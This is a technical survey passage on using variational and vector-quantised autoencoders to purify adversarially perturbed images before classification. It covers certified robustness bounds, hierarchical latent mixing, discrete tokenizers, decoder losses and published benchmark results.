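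The extra penalty changes the codes that the decoder receives, although it does not enter the decoder's gradient. It pulls the codes of neighbouring images together, which may raise the clean reconstruction error when two similar training images need different codes.

In a second paper, *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) no longer use attacks in training. They observe that a VAE often fails to encode its own output consistently. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the image drifted away from the original. Their method therefore encodes a training image as z, decodes z into a new image, encodes that image as z′ and rewards a z′ close to ρz, where ρ is a fixed number near 1. The reward is the log-density of z′ under a Gaussian with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ², so the penalty for a given distance from ρz grows as ρ approaches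 1. For z = 1 and z′ = 1.3, the quadratic penalty is about 0.4 nats at ρ = 0.9 and 2.4 nats at ρ = 0.99.

This takes much less computation than running PGD at every step, and it can repair a trained VAE without the original training data. Cemgil and colleagues report robust codes on ColorMNIST and CelebA but offer no formal guarantee. The method trains the encoder on images that the decoder generates, but an attacker can choose other images. In their work on HMC, Kuzina and colleagues report that earlier defences for VAEs did not generalise well across datasets.

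### Certified limits on sensitivity

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto et al., 2021) limits the slope of the encoder and decoder everywhere, so that the guarantee holds for every input and every attack. A network has Lipschitz constant M if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Md. To enforce a constant M on a network with L layers, the method uses orthonormal weight matrices and an activation function, neither of which can stretch its input. It then multiplies the output of each layer by M^(1/L), which is about 1.71 for M = 5 and three layers. Training maximises the usual ELBO under this constraint.

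Let a be the Lipschitz constant of the decoder and b that of the encoder's mean, and fix the standard deviations σ of the code. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. The perturbation moves the mean code by at most b‖δ‖.
2. With the noise included, the expected squared distance between a code for x and a code for x + δ is at most b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖².
3. If the two codes are less than r/a apart, the reconstructions are less than r apart.
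4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the codes are further apart than r/a is at most the expected squared distance divided by (r/a)².

The reconstructions therefore stay within r of each other with probability at least p if

‖δ‖ ≤ √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

For a = b = 5, r = 8, p = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, this gives √(0.5 · 2.56 − 0.04) / 5 ≈ 0.22. With a = b = 10, it gives about 0.05. A second bound in the same theorem is better when p is high. For a ten-dimensional code at p = 0.99, it certifies perturbations up to about 0.13, while the formula above gives no bound.

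More noise reduces the guarantee in this formula, whereas a larger σ appears to increase it in Camuto and colleagues' bound. Barrett and colleagues treat noise as extra movement of the code and hold the decoder's slope fixed, so their formula leaves out the benefit of noise during training. Raising ‖σ‖ from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers the certified length only from 0.22 to 0.20, and the Lipschitz constants mattered far more in their experiments.

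A purifier that decodes the mean has a simpler and stronger guarantee. Its output moves by at most ab‖δ‖, so it is certain to stay within 8 of the clean reconstruction for every perturbation of norm up to 8/25 = 0.32.

An ℓ2 length of 0.32 is still short. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it changes each by about 0.011, or three 8-bit steps, compared with 76 steps under the usual ℓ∞ budget. The limit r = 8 is also generous, since an image at a distance of 3.82 already looked like a different digit in Morlock and Wang's attack on the code space. With r = 3.82, the certified length for a purifier that decodes the mean falls to 0.15. The guarantee covers only distance, so the classifier can still give the wrong label.

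Barrett and colleagues estimated the actual margins with maximum damage attacks and found them larger than the certified ones, often much larger. On MNIST, every VAE with constrained slopes had a larger average margin than a standard VAE, and smaller constants gave larger margins but worse reconstructions. The useful constants were between about five and ten. With smaller ones, the reconstructions deteriorated too much, and with larger ones, the VAEs were about as robust as standard ones.

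Faithful reconstruction does not by itself require such steep networks. If two images lie a distance D apart and the purifier reproduces each with an error of at most e, their reconstructions are at least D − 2e apart. The reconstruction map must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 − 2e/D, which is 0.6 for D = 10 and e = 2. Constants of a = b = 5 allow up to 25. The degradation that Barrett and colleagues measured may thus come largely from how they constrain the networks. A decoder with a limited slope needs widely spaced codes to produce different images, and without a larger β their VAEs spread the codes far beyond the prior. Raising β brought the codes back towards the prior, which restores the VAE's ability to generate images from it but leaves the decoder less room to produce distinct images.

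## Several latent levels and discrete codes

Limiting how sharply a VAE's output can change with its input makes the VAE harder to attack but blurs its output. On photographs, much of the blur arises because a single small latent code can't hold the detail of a natural image, even without that limit. Hierarchical VAEs add more codes to hold the detail. Vector-quantised autoencoders instead choose every code from a finite list.

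### Why one small code blurs photographs

When several images share a code, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average. Suppose a code records that a patch has black and white stripes one pixel wide, but not which pixels are black. If the decoder guesses, it is right half the time and wrong in every pixel otherwise, for an average squared error of 0.5 per pixel. A uniform grey patch has an error of 0.25, so training moves the decoder towards grey and the stripes disappear. Hair, grass and fabric have far more of these details than handwritten digits do.

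A hierarchical VAE divides the image among several codes, ordered from coarse to fine. To generate an image, it draws the coarsest code from a fixed prior, draws each finer code from a distribution that depends on the coarser ones, and decodes the result. The encoder works in the same order and chooses each code from the image and the coarser codes. The KL term becomes a sum over levels:

KL = Σ E[KL(q(zᵢ | x, coarser codes) ‖ p(zᵢ | coarser codes))]

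A fine code therefore adds to the KL term only where the image differs from what the coarser codes predict. The coarse codes can hold the pose of a head and the colour of the hair, while the fine ones hold the position of individual strands.

NVAE, which Arash Vahdat and Jan Kautz published in 2020, is a deep model of this kind. In *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Serez, Cristani and colleagues trained an NVAE with 706 million parameters on 64 × 64 pixel images of faces. The model has 24 latent levels, eight at each of three resolutions.

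### Fine levels carry detail and perturbations

Fine levels restore the detail that a small code loses, but they also let perturbations through. Most attacks change pixels slightly, in patterns that resemble faint texture, so a level that records texture faithfully also records the attack.

Judging by the linear model, a hierarchy might avoid this dilemma when its coarse codes predict fine detail well. The gain along a retained direction was 1 − s/λ, where s is the decoder variance. For a fine level, λ becomes the variance that remains after prediction from the coarser codes. At s = 0.1, a single-level VAE passes 60% of a perturbation along a direction of variance 0.25. If the coarse codes predict that detail well enough to leave a variance of 0.08, which is below s, the fine level does not encode the direction and the gain falls to 0, yet the output still shows the predicted detail. The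 prediction has to be nonlinear, because principal directions are uncorrelated. This works only while the coarse codes stay the same, since an attack that changes them also changes every detail that depends on them.

### Replacing fine codes with fresh samples

Serez and colleagues use a trained hierarchical generator as a purifier without training it further. They assume that the class of an image depends mostly on its coarse content, while an attack with a small budget mostly changes fine detail. The purifier takes three steps:

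1. Encode the image to obtain one code per level.
2. Draw a fresh code for each level from the prior, as if generating a new image.
3. Mix the two at every level and decode the result.

The mixing rule is

mixed code = (1 − a) · encoded code + a · sampled code

where a rises from coarse to fine. In the linear schedule, a is the level's position divided by the number of levels, counting from the coarsest. A cosine schedule changes more slowly at both ends. For four levels, the values are:

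| Level | Linear a | Cosine a | Shift left from 0.4, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coarsest) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| 4 (finest) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows the shift that remains if an attack shifts the encoded code by 0.4 at every level. Mixing protects by multiplying the shift by 1 − a. As in the linear VAE, sampling does not reduce the average shift further. Mixing also pulls codes towards the centre of the prior. At a = 0.5, mixing two independent standard Gaussian codes gives a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the decoder receives less varied codes than it would during ordinary generation.

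On two of their three tasks, Serez and colleagues had to cap a at 0.7 because higher values reduced clean accuracy too much. With that cap, at least 30% of any shift remains, even at the finest level. When the class depends on detail, the method therefore has the same trade-off as other purifiers between removing the shift and preserving clean accuracy.

Serez and colleagues also optimised a separate value of a for each level to maximise accuracy on FGSM examples made against the purifier with a = 0 at every level. For identity recognition, the resulting values rose from coarse levels to fine ones. For gender and car types, the schedules preserved a few intermediate levels and replaced most of the others. The gender schedule worked well against DeepFool but not against Carlini-Wagner, so tuning on one attack did not carry over reliably to another.

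### Comparison with ND-VAE and A-VAE

*Noisy-Defense Variational Auto-Encoder (ND-VAE)* (Jalalipour and Rekabdar, 2023) also uses NVAE's architecture but trains it for purification. It combines NVAE with Defense-VAE, trains on noisy images and adds a noise filter. Jalalipour and Rekabdar report that, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it removes both familiar and unfamiliar attacks while preserving detail. Neither dataset contains much fine texture, so the later tests on faces and cars are more informative about the value of several latent levels.

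Jianli Zhou, Chao Liang and Jun Chen developed A-VAE for face recognition in 2020. It is designed to keep coarse features and clean up the details. Serez and colleagues' implementation first shrinks every image to 32 × 32 pixels. If it shrinks a 256 × 256 image by averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε cancels out. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can instead shift a whole block by +ε, and that perturbation survives at full strength.

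Serez and colleagues compared these purifiers on three tasks:

| Task | Generator | Levels | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | StyleGAN2 | 18 | 256 × 256 |
| 100 celebrity identities | NVAE | 24 | 64 × 64 |
| Four types of car | StyleGAN2 | 16 | 128 × 128 |

StyleGAN2 is a GAN whose generator takes a separate code at each of several layers. It has no encoder, so Serez and colleagues added encoders trained by other researchers. Because reconstructions with these encoders are imperfect, the team used StyleGAN2 for coarse tasks and NVAE for the identity task.

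The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks targeted the full pipeline under ℓ2 budgets and used EOT to average gradients over up to 32 random runs. For each of 100 test images, the attacker looked for the smallest perturbation that caused an error. The success rate at a given budget is the share of images for which this perturbation was within the budget.

ND-VAE generally did best on identities and cars, with the mixing method close behind. On gender, all the purifiers performed similarly, and adversarially training the classifier worked much better than any of them. Under AutoAttack, however, the adversarially trained gender classifier failed, and ND-VAE kept its lead on identities and cars.

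With 100 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five points, so the test can't distinguish purifiers that differ by only a few points. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. ND-VAE was trained on FGSM examples and used only one or two resolutions, while the 24-level NVAE was trained only on clean faces. Training on attacks may explain ND-VAE's lead better than its architecture does.

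Random schedules give more direct evidence about the order of the levels. Serez and colleagues drew 512 random sets of values for a and measured how consistently each set rose from coarse to fine. This measure's correlation with accuracy was 0.607 on identities, 0.267 on gender and 0.211 on cars, which accounts for about 37%, 7% and 4% of the variation. Serez and colleagues suggest that identity depends on features spread over many levels, whereas gender and car type depend on a few. A defender with a coarse task may therefore gain more from finding the right levels to preserve than from following a smooth schedule.

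Serez and colleagues describe the method as training-free because a defender sets at most a few dozen values of a, but it requires a suitable generator that has already been trained. They had to train the NVAE themselves, for 600 epochs.

### Attacks through the coarse levels

Preserving the coarse codes protects a classifier only if a small perturbation can't change them much. Serez and colleagues argue that it can't, because coarse codes control global features and the perturbation budget limits the attacker to imperceptible details. However, an encoder can be sensitive to tiny changes in its input even when its code describes global features.

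Kuzina and colleagues had already exploited this in 2021 to attack codes. They took an NVAE trained on CelebA and searched for a perturbation that would match the coarsest codes of one face to those of another, ignoring the finer levels. They made 45 attacked images from 15 originals and three targets. The table gives the average multiscale SSIM.

| Coarsest levels attacked | Attacked and original input | Attacked and clean reconstruction | Attacked and target reconstruction |
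|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Attacking one level was enough to make the reconstruction resemble the target more than the original face. The reconstructions took on the target's head position, hairstyle and smile, although the inputs hardly changed. Attacking eight levels was less effective, perhaps because the same perturbation then had to match many more codes.

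With 24 levels, the linear schedule keeps 96% of the encoded code at the coarsest level and at least 83% at each of the first four, so it preserves the codes that these attacks change. This undermines Serez and colleagues' explanation of why the mixing method works, but it doesn't show that the method fails. The full-pipeline attackers in their tests could also have used the coarse levels, and the method still did about as well as trained purifiers.

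A detector might also be able to identify the attacked faces. Kuzina and colleagues computed versions of the negative ELBO that replace the encoder's distribution with the prior at some levels. Attacked images scored worse than real ones at every setting, but the attackers had not tried to keep this score low.

Kuzina and colleagues later reported that HMC correction of the codes, described earlier for single-level VAEs, consistently improved NVAE's robustness too. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) describes a model that instead replaces the part the attack exploits. It gets its coarsest information from a discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into slow and fast variations in brightness. In attacks on 50 test images per dataset, its reconstructions generally changed less than those of VDVAE, another very deep VAE. This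 is probably partly because the standard cosine transform preserves distances, so it can't enlarge a small perturbation as a trained encoder can.

### Hierarchy with a total-correlation penalty

Adding latent levels is not enough to make a VAE robust. Willetts and colleagues obtained robust hierarchical models only when they changed both the training loss and the connections to the decoder.

Their loss penalises total correlation, which measures how strongly the dimensions of the code depend on one another across the whole dataset:

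TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · … )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over all training images, and the subscripts number the dimensions of a code. For two Gaussian dimensions with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is 0 for ρ = 0 and about 0.83 nats for ρ = 0.9. Willetts and colleagues argue that attackers exploit gaps between the codes of different images, where training doesn't constrain the decoder. A gap that isn't parallel to the axes makes the dimensions dependent, so the penalty tends to close it. A large β also closes gaps, but the reconstruction loses more of the image.

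With a single level, the penalty made targeted attacks harder but still lowered reconstruction quality. Willetts and colleagues then applied it to a simple hierarchy in which each level feeds only the next one and the decoder sees only the finest code, but robustness did not improve. They suspect that the attacker could ignore the other levels and manipulate only the finest code.

In their Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder receives the codes of all levels, and training maximises

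ELBO − (β − 1) · TC(coarsest code)

The attacker now has to match several codes at once. When the attacker tried to turn Hugh Jackman into Anna Wintour, the Seatbelt-VAE's output still looked like Jackman. The single-level model with the penalty produced a face that didn't closely resemble either of them. At high β, the Seatbelt-VAE also kept facial features that the single-level model lost.

Willetts and colleagues also ran a test closer to purification, in which they trained classifiers on the reconstructions. The attacker chose a target image of another class and tried to match its code. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack. The clean figures are the attacked accuracies plus the reported drops.

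| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary VAE | One level with TC penalty | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully connected | 52 → 17 | 51 → 22 | 50 → 35 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 67 → 13 | 64 → 36 | 67 → 41 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 49 → 17 | 46 → 25 | 47 → 38 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 44 → 7 | 42 → 32 | 41 → 34 |

Together, the penalty and the hierarchy raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 28 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most three points. With the convolutional classifiers, most of the gain came from the penalty, and the hierarchy added only two points on CIFAR-10 and five on SVHN. With the fully connected classifiers, the hierarchy added 13 points on both datasets.

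These purifiers would have little practical use, because their best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 49%, compared with well over 90% for an ordinary classifier. The attack also optimised the match between codes rather than the classifier's error, so an attacker who targeted the label directly could probably cause more misclassifications.

### Vector-quantised codes

A vector-quantised autoencoder replaces the encoder's output at each position with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of K vectors. The decoder receives only these entries. Aaron van den Oord, Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu introduced the approach in 2017 with VQ-VAE.

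A discrete code has a hard limit on the information it can carry. An 8 × 8 grid of positions with 512 possible entries each holds at most 64 × 9 = 576 bits, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits.

The codebook divides the space of encoder outputs into cells, each containing the points closest to one entry. A change within a cell does not affect the reconstruction. Suppose the codebook has entries at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. If an attack moves the encoder's output from 0.3 to 0.4, the decoder still receives 0. If it moves the output from 0.45 to 0.55, the decoder receives 1 instead of 0, so a shift of 0.1 becomes a shift of 1.

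An image has many positions, and some of them usually lie near a cell boundary. If a perturbation has a 5% chance of pushing each position across a boundary, independently of the others, the chance that all 128 positions stay in their cells is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.1%. Quantization is therefore unlikely to remove the perturbation exactly, though one changed entry may do no harm.

Quantisation also complicates the attacker's gradient, which is zero inside a cell and undefined at a boundary. Training has the same problem, and the usual solution is a straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient as if the quantiser returned its input unchanged. An attacker can use the same estimator, which is a case of BPDA.

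### Tests of discrete codes

Few studies have tested vector-quantised autoencoders as purifiers against attacks on a classifier's inputs. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) uses one against poisoned training data. It rebuilds CIFAR-10 training images before a ResNet-18 trains on them and reports near-perfect protection against three kinds of poisoning. Without a GAN loss, the discrete code still removed the poison, but the reconstructions were blurry and the classifier became less accurate. JPEG compression also kept the poisoning success rate between 0% and 1.78%, so these attacks are easy to remove, and stopping them is little evidence of what discrete codes contribute. The attacks also differ from a full-pipeline attack, in which the attacker adapts each image to the purifier.

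Discrete image tokenizers are vector-quantised autoencoders that turn images into sequences of codebook entries, or tokens, for larger models. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) describe *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* as the first study of this subject. They used AutoAttack with a straight-through gradient to attack classifiers that take the tokens directly as input. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok from 99.2% to 0.0%.

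In a related test, attacks that failed to fool the classifier still changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens, so quantization had not removed the small changes to the image. Many of the new tokens must have carried much the same information as the old ones, or the attacks would have succeeded.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also trained the encoder on attacked images, as Cemgil and colleagues did with an ordinary VAE, so that its output stayed close to the original output for the clean image. They left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. With a training budget of 8/255, UniTok's accuracy on Imagenette at 4/255 rose from 0.0% to 82.7%, and its clean accuracy fell only to 97.8%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy at 4/255 reached 23.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 67.3% to 58.3%. The gains evidently came from training the encoder, since the codebook did not change.

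A purifier decodes the tokens back into an image before classification. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the classifier ranks every pair incorrectly.

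Across the four tokenizers, average AUC on clean reconstructions ranged from 0.847 to 0.954. A full-pipeline attack at 2/255 lowered it to 0.013 or less for all of them, although the attack could change each pixel by only one 8-bit step, since pixel values ran from −1 to 1. These discrete codes therefore gave almost no protection, but the tokenizers' developers had not designed them as purifiers, and a smaller codebook might remove more of the perturbation.

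Loughzali and colleagues also separated the effect of changing tokens from that of moving the encoder's output a long way. One attack pushed each output towards the nearest boundary between codebook entries, and its objective did not reward moving the output further once the token had changed. It changed more than 96% of tokens on average, yet AUC on the reconstructions fell by less than 0.01. The full-pipeline attack changed fewer tokens, between 44% and 85%, but made classification fail. Neighbouring codebook entries probably decode to similar patches, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of a purifier's sensitivity.

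Fine-tuning the encoder, the decoder or both seemed to help until the attacker took the defence into account. AUC on the reconstructions was between 0.858 and 0.996 against attacks computed beforehand. Under BPDA, it fell to about zero for the three tokenizers with learned codebooks. The fourth, which rounds each value to a fixed grid, had an AUC between 0.014 and 0.781 on the retina and skin images.

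Loughzali and colleagues' fine-tuning on medical images may have failed because of too little training rather than a limit of discrete codes. They used 128 images per dataset and attacks computed in advance, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who succeeded in training the encoder, used more than a million photographs and recomputed the attack at every step. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' classifiers also took tokens as input, so their results don't show how robust the retrained encoder would be to an attack through the decoder.

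## Decoder design, training loss and blur

When the latent code leaves part of an image uncertain, the training loss determines how the decoder fills it in. Squared error favours blur, while an adversarial loss favours sharp detail that may be wrong. Blur and incorrect detail can each mislead a classifier, and neither by itself determines how much of a perturbation remains in the reconstruction.

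### Why squared error produces blur

Take a row of eight pixels that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right. In image A the edge comes after the third pixel, and in image B after the fifth. Both images are equally common, and the code records only that there is an edge. The images differ in the fourth and fifth pixels. If the decoder gives both of these the value v, the expected squared error is

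v² + (1 − v)²

The expected error is lowest at v = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so the best output has a grey band two pixels wide that neither image contains. A decoder that always draws A has an error of 0 half the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 1. If A has a probability of 0.8, the best band is a lighter grey with v = 0.8, and the expected error is 0.32.

The band, like the grey patch that replaced fine stripes in the earlier example, is an average of the images compatible with the code, weighted by their probabilities. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, point out that an average of valid images need not be a valid image. They added noise to a picture made of 100 small squares, each holding an MNIST digit or nothing, and the denoiser with the lowest squared error returned blurred digits. Choosing the most probable image avoided the blur but produced more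 empty squares as the noise increased. Empty squares made up about 9% of the collection and were all identical, so under heavy noise an empty square was more probable than any individual digit image.

### Bernoulli and Gaussian decoders

A Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance s minimises squared error, so it draws the grey band. A Bernoulli decoder treats each output value as the probability that the pixel is white. Its best output is also the average, so the band stays grey, but its loss weights errors differently. If the average is m, a small error e adds about e²/(2m(1 − m)) to the loss, as it would for a Gaussian with variance m(1 − m). That variance is 0.25 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.01 for a nearly black one. A Bernoulli decoder therefore requires the code to hold more detail than a Gaussian decoder with s = 1, especially in nearly black and nearly white areas such as those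 in MNIST images.

Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, learn the variance instead. Their σ-VAE uses one variance σ² for all pixels and minimises

D · ln σ + D · MSE/(2σ²) + KL

where D is the number of pixel values. For a given reconstruction error, the best σ² is the MSE itself. As reconstructions improve, σ² falls and the remaining errors cost more, so the code takes in further detail until the rise in the KL term outweighs the gain.

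The table gives their Fréchet inception distance (FID) results for newly generated images. FID compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images, and lower values mean the sets are more alike.

| Decoder | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | 43.3 | 177.6 | 284.5 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 112.5 | 186.5 | 293.7 |
| Gaussian, variance 1, tuned β | 27.9 | 61.6 | 103.0 |
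| Gaussian, learned variance for each pixel | 114.7 | 159.3 | 131.0 |
| Gaussian, one learned variance | 22.3 | 60.7 | 116.1 |

A VAE that generates good images may still be a poor purifier. On SVHN, the learned variance corresponded to a β of about 0.006 for a decoder with variance 1. In the linear model, the purifier removes directions whose variance is below a threshold, and this β lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.006. The classifier then receives more of the original texture but also more of the perturbation. Rybkin and colleagues did not test any attacks.

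A separate variance for each pixel gave a better ELBO than a shared variance, but worse images. Rybkin and colleagues suspect this is because the model concentrates on the pixels it can predict well. In a purifier, such a decoder could assign a high variance to the grey band where it is uncertain, but the classifier receives only the average image, not the variances.

Rybkin and colleagues also tried decoders that assign a probability to each of the 256 possible pixel values. These can represent "black or white, but not grey". But sampling the two uncertain pixels separately makes one black and the other white half the time, which matches neither A nor B. Averaging produces grey again.

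### Perceptual and adversarial losses

A perceptual loss trains the decoder to minimise a feature distance such as LPIPS. If a feature responds to an edge anywhere in the row, it has the same value for A and B but a different value for the grey band. The decoder therefore achieves a lower loss by drawing a sharp edge, even in the wrong place, so the classifier receives texture of the right general kind. But the decoder can also produce unnatural artefacts without penalty if they leave the features unchanged. If the pretrained network that computes the features resembles the classifier under attack, the purifier may also learn to preserve the features that the attacker perturbs, as with the classification loss in PuVAE.

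An adversarial loss trains the decoder against a second network, as in a GAN. Since no real row has a grey band, the second network learns to recognise the band, and the decoder has to produce a sharp edge instead. If the decoder chooses the edge's position at random, its expected squared error is 1 instead of 0.5. The invented position is harmless if the class depends only on whether an edge is present. If the class depends on where the edge is, a grey band gives the classifier weak evidence for both classes, but a misplaced sharp edge gives it strong evidence for the wrong one.

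### Why an output can look real and be less faithful

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict is not specific to squared error. They define realism by the distribution of outputs: a decoder is perfectly realistic if its outputs, taken together, have the same distribution as real images. For a decoder whose average distortion is at most D, the smallest possible departure from realism is

P(D) = min d(p_real, p_output), with average distortion ≤ D

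where d measures the difference between two distributions. P never rises as D increases, whatever the distortion measure, so a stricter limit on distortion can only keep the best achievable realism the same or reduce it. The trade-off tends to be less severe for measures that capture the content of an image, such as distances between network features.

Perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum squared error, which lowers PSNR by at most about 3 dB. A decoder can achieve perfect realism within this limit by drawing at random from the images compatible with the code. The edge example reaches the limit exactly, with an error of 1 instead of 0.5. Blau and Michaeli also trained denoisers with increasing weight on an adversarial loss, and the results gradually became sharper and less accurate.

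The trade-off between fidelity and realism holds for a given code. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) notes that it disappears if the code allows perfect reproduction, and *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes a three-way trade-off that includes the size of the code. A larger code can therefore improve both fidelity and realism, but it may also carry more of the perturbation.

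Making the output more realistic does not necessarily let the perturbation back in. In the linear example with s = 0.5, the purifier drops the directions of variance 0.25 and 0.01. Filling them with random values of the same variance makes the output more realistic but doubles their contribution to the squared error, from 0.26 to 0.52. The gain along both directions stays at 0 because the new values do not depend on the input. Most decoders, however, compute the added detail from the code, so an attacker who changes the code can change that detail too.

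### Realistic reconstructions under attack

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether realism makes a purifier harder to attack. They used learned image codecs with a VAE-like structure, whose training loss penalises file size and distortion and can also reward realism. Two codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting, so the same network can produce plain or realistic reconstructions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet under the strongest full-pipeline attack they tried on each codec.

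| Codec | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80 | 26.68 | 12.20 |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06 | 39.00 | 21.10 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 16.30 | 8.60 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 34.50 | 21.18 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 5.19 | 0.24 |

Higher realism also raised clean accuracy, which accounts for part of the gain under attack. But with CRDR at 8/255, accuracy under attack was 34% of clean accuracy at high realism and 19% at low realism, so the attack also did proportionally less damage at high realism.

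Most of these attacks used only 10 PGD steps. With 400 steps on 5,000 images, higher realism still helped CRDR, but the classifier mislabelled most of the images. Accuracy at 4/255 was 19.22% at high realism and 7.68% at low realism. At 8/255, it was 6.46% and 1.52%, respectively.

Räber and colleagues attribute the advantage to realism and not to gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the weakness. They found that the loss varied about as irregularly around an attacked image at high realism as at low realism (0.316 and 0.334), although the classifier alone gave only 0.054. They describe the codecs as partially robust, acknowledge that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent, and call for stronger attacks. They did not test codecs based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images, because these required too much computation.

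Invented texture may explain these results by hiding the perturbation, or by giving the classifier images like those it was trained on, without the artefacts of plain compression. Retraining the classifier on low-realism reconstructions, as Li and Ji did with Defense-VAE's output, would help distinguish between these explanations. Räber and colleagues also found that robust accuracy rose steadily with realism but was highest at an intermediate level of distortion. This optimal distortion was higher for more realistic codecs, which suggests that artefacts limit how strongly a plain codec can compress.

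The attacks could alter the invented texture while leaving it realistic, so the texture does not stop an attacker who can change the code. CRDR also lowered the accuracy of all 11 adversarially robust classifiers tested, on both clean and attacked images. At 8/255, one of them scored 51.10% without CRDR and 46.04% with it. Realistic compression therefore helped ordinary classifiers but did not improve on the strongest existing defences.

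### Skip connections, strong decoders and class labels

A skip connection copies features from the encoder directly to the decoder, bypassing the code. A simple version mixes the input into the output:

R(x) = (1 − a) · g(z) + a · x

In the linear example with s = 0.5, setting a = 0.5 reduces the squared clean error from 0.5725 to 0.143. But the gain along the direction of variance 0.25 rises from 0 to 0.5, so an attack that shifts the input by 0.3 along it now shifts the output by 0.15. If a is also trained on clean images, setting a = 1 gives perfect reconstruction, but the purifier then returns its input unchanged. The KL term doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the information that passes through the code.

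Li and Ji said they trained on pairs of attacked and clean examples to avoid reproducing perturbations. This training would also penalise a skip connection that lets the training attacks through, though not necessarily one that lets unfamiliar attacks through.

A very strong decoder can instead ignore the code. An autoregressive decoder generates each pixel based on the pixels already generated. In the edge example, it can sample the fourth pixel at random and match the fifth to it, producing a sharp edge without using the code to determine its position. Rybkin and colleagues note that latent codes in such models may omit important features because the decoder models them internally. If the omitted features include those that identify the class, the purifier produces a convincing image of an arbitrary class, even without an attack.

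A class-conditional decoder has a similar weakness when it receives the wrong label, as Hwang and colleagues saw in PuVAE. The classifier may then give a wrong answer with high confidence, so rejecting low-confidence predictions wouldn't catch the error.

### Rebuilding an image patch by patch

In *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, Luo and Pfister (2018) use a VAE to reconstruct a photograph in square patches instead of compressing the whole image into one small code. They average the reconstructions where patches overlap, and the stride, or distance between neighbouring patches, controls the overlap. With patches 64 pixels wide and a stride of 32, four reconstructions cover most pixels, and averaging them reduces independent errors. Averaging does not remove a perturbation that survives in all four. Luo and Pfister observed that smaller strides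 gave better images but tended to preserve more of the attack.

The joins between patches left visible edges, so a 5 × 5 smoothing filter was applied to the whole image. β was reduced and training was extended to compensate for the extra blur. The filter raised accuracy by roughly 10% on both clean and attacked images. It probably removes some perturbations itself, but the comparison does not include the filter without the VAE.

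They tested the method on 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The classifier, Inception V3, scored 94.5% on the clean images. The table gives its percentage accuracy under FGSM. Attack size is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image. The ensemble averages the outputs of four patch VAEs.

| Attack size | No purifier | JPEG, quality 23 | JPEG, quality 10 | VAE, stride 32 | VAE, stride 64 | Ensemble |
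|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 35.0 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 84.5 |
| 0.066 | 21.5 | 59.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| 0.167 | 25.3 | 40.1 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.4 |

Higher-quality JPEG preserved detail that helped against the smallest attack, but it also preserved too much of the largest attack's perturbation. The two strides showed the same trade-off, with differences of at most two points. Averaging the VAEs also helped against small attacks and hurt against large ones.

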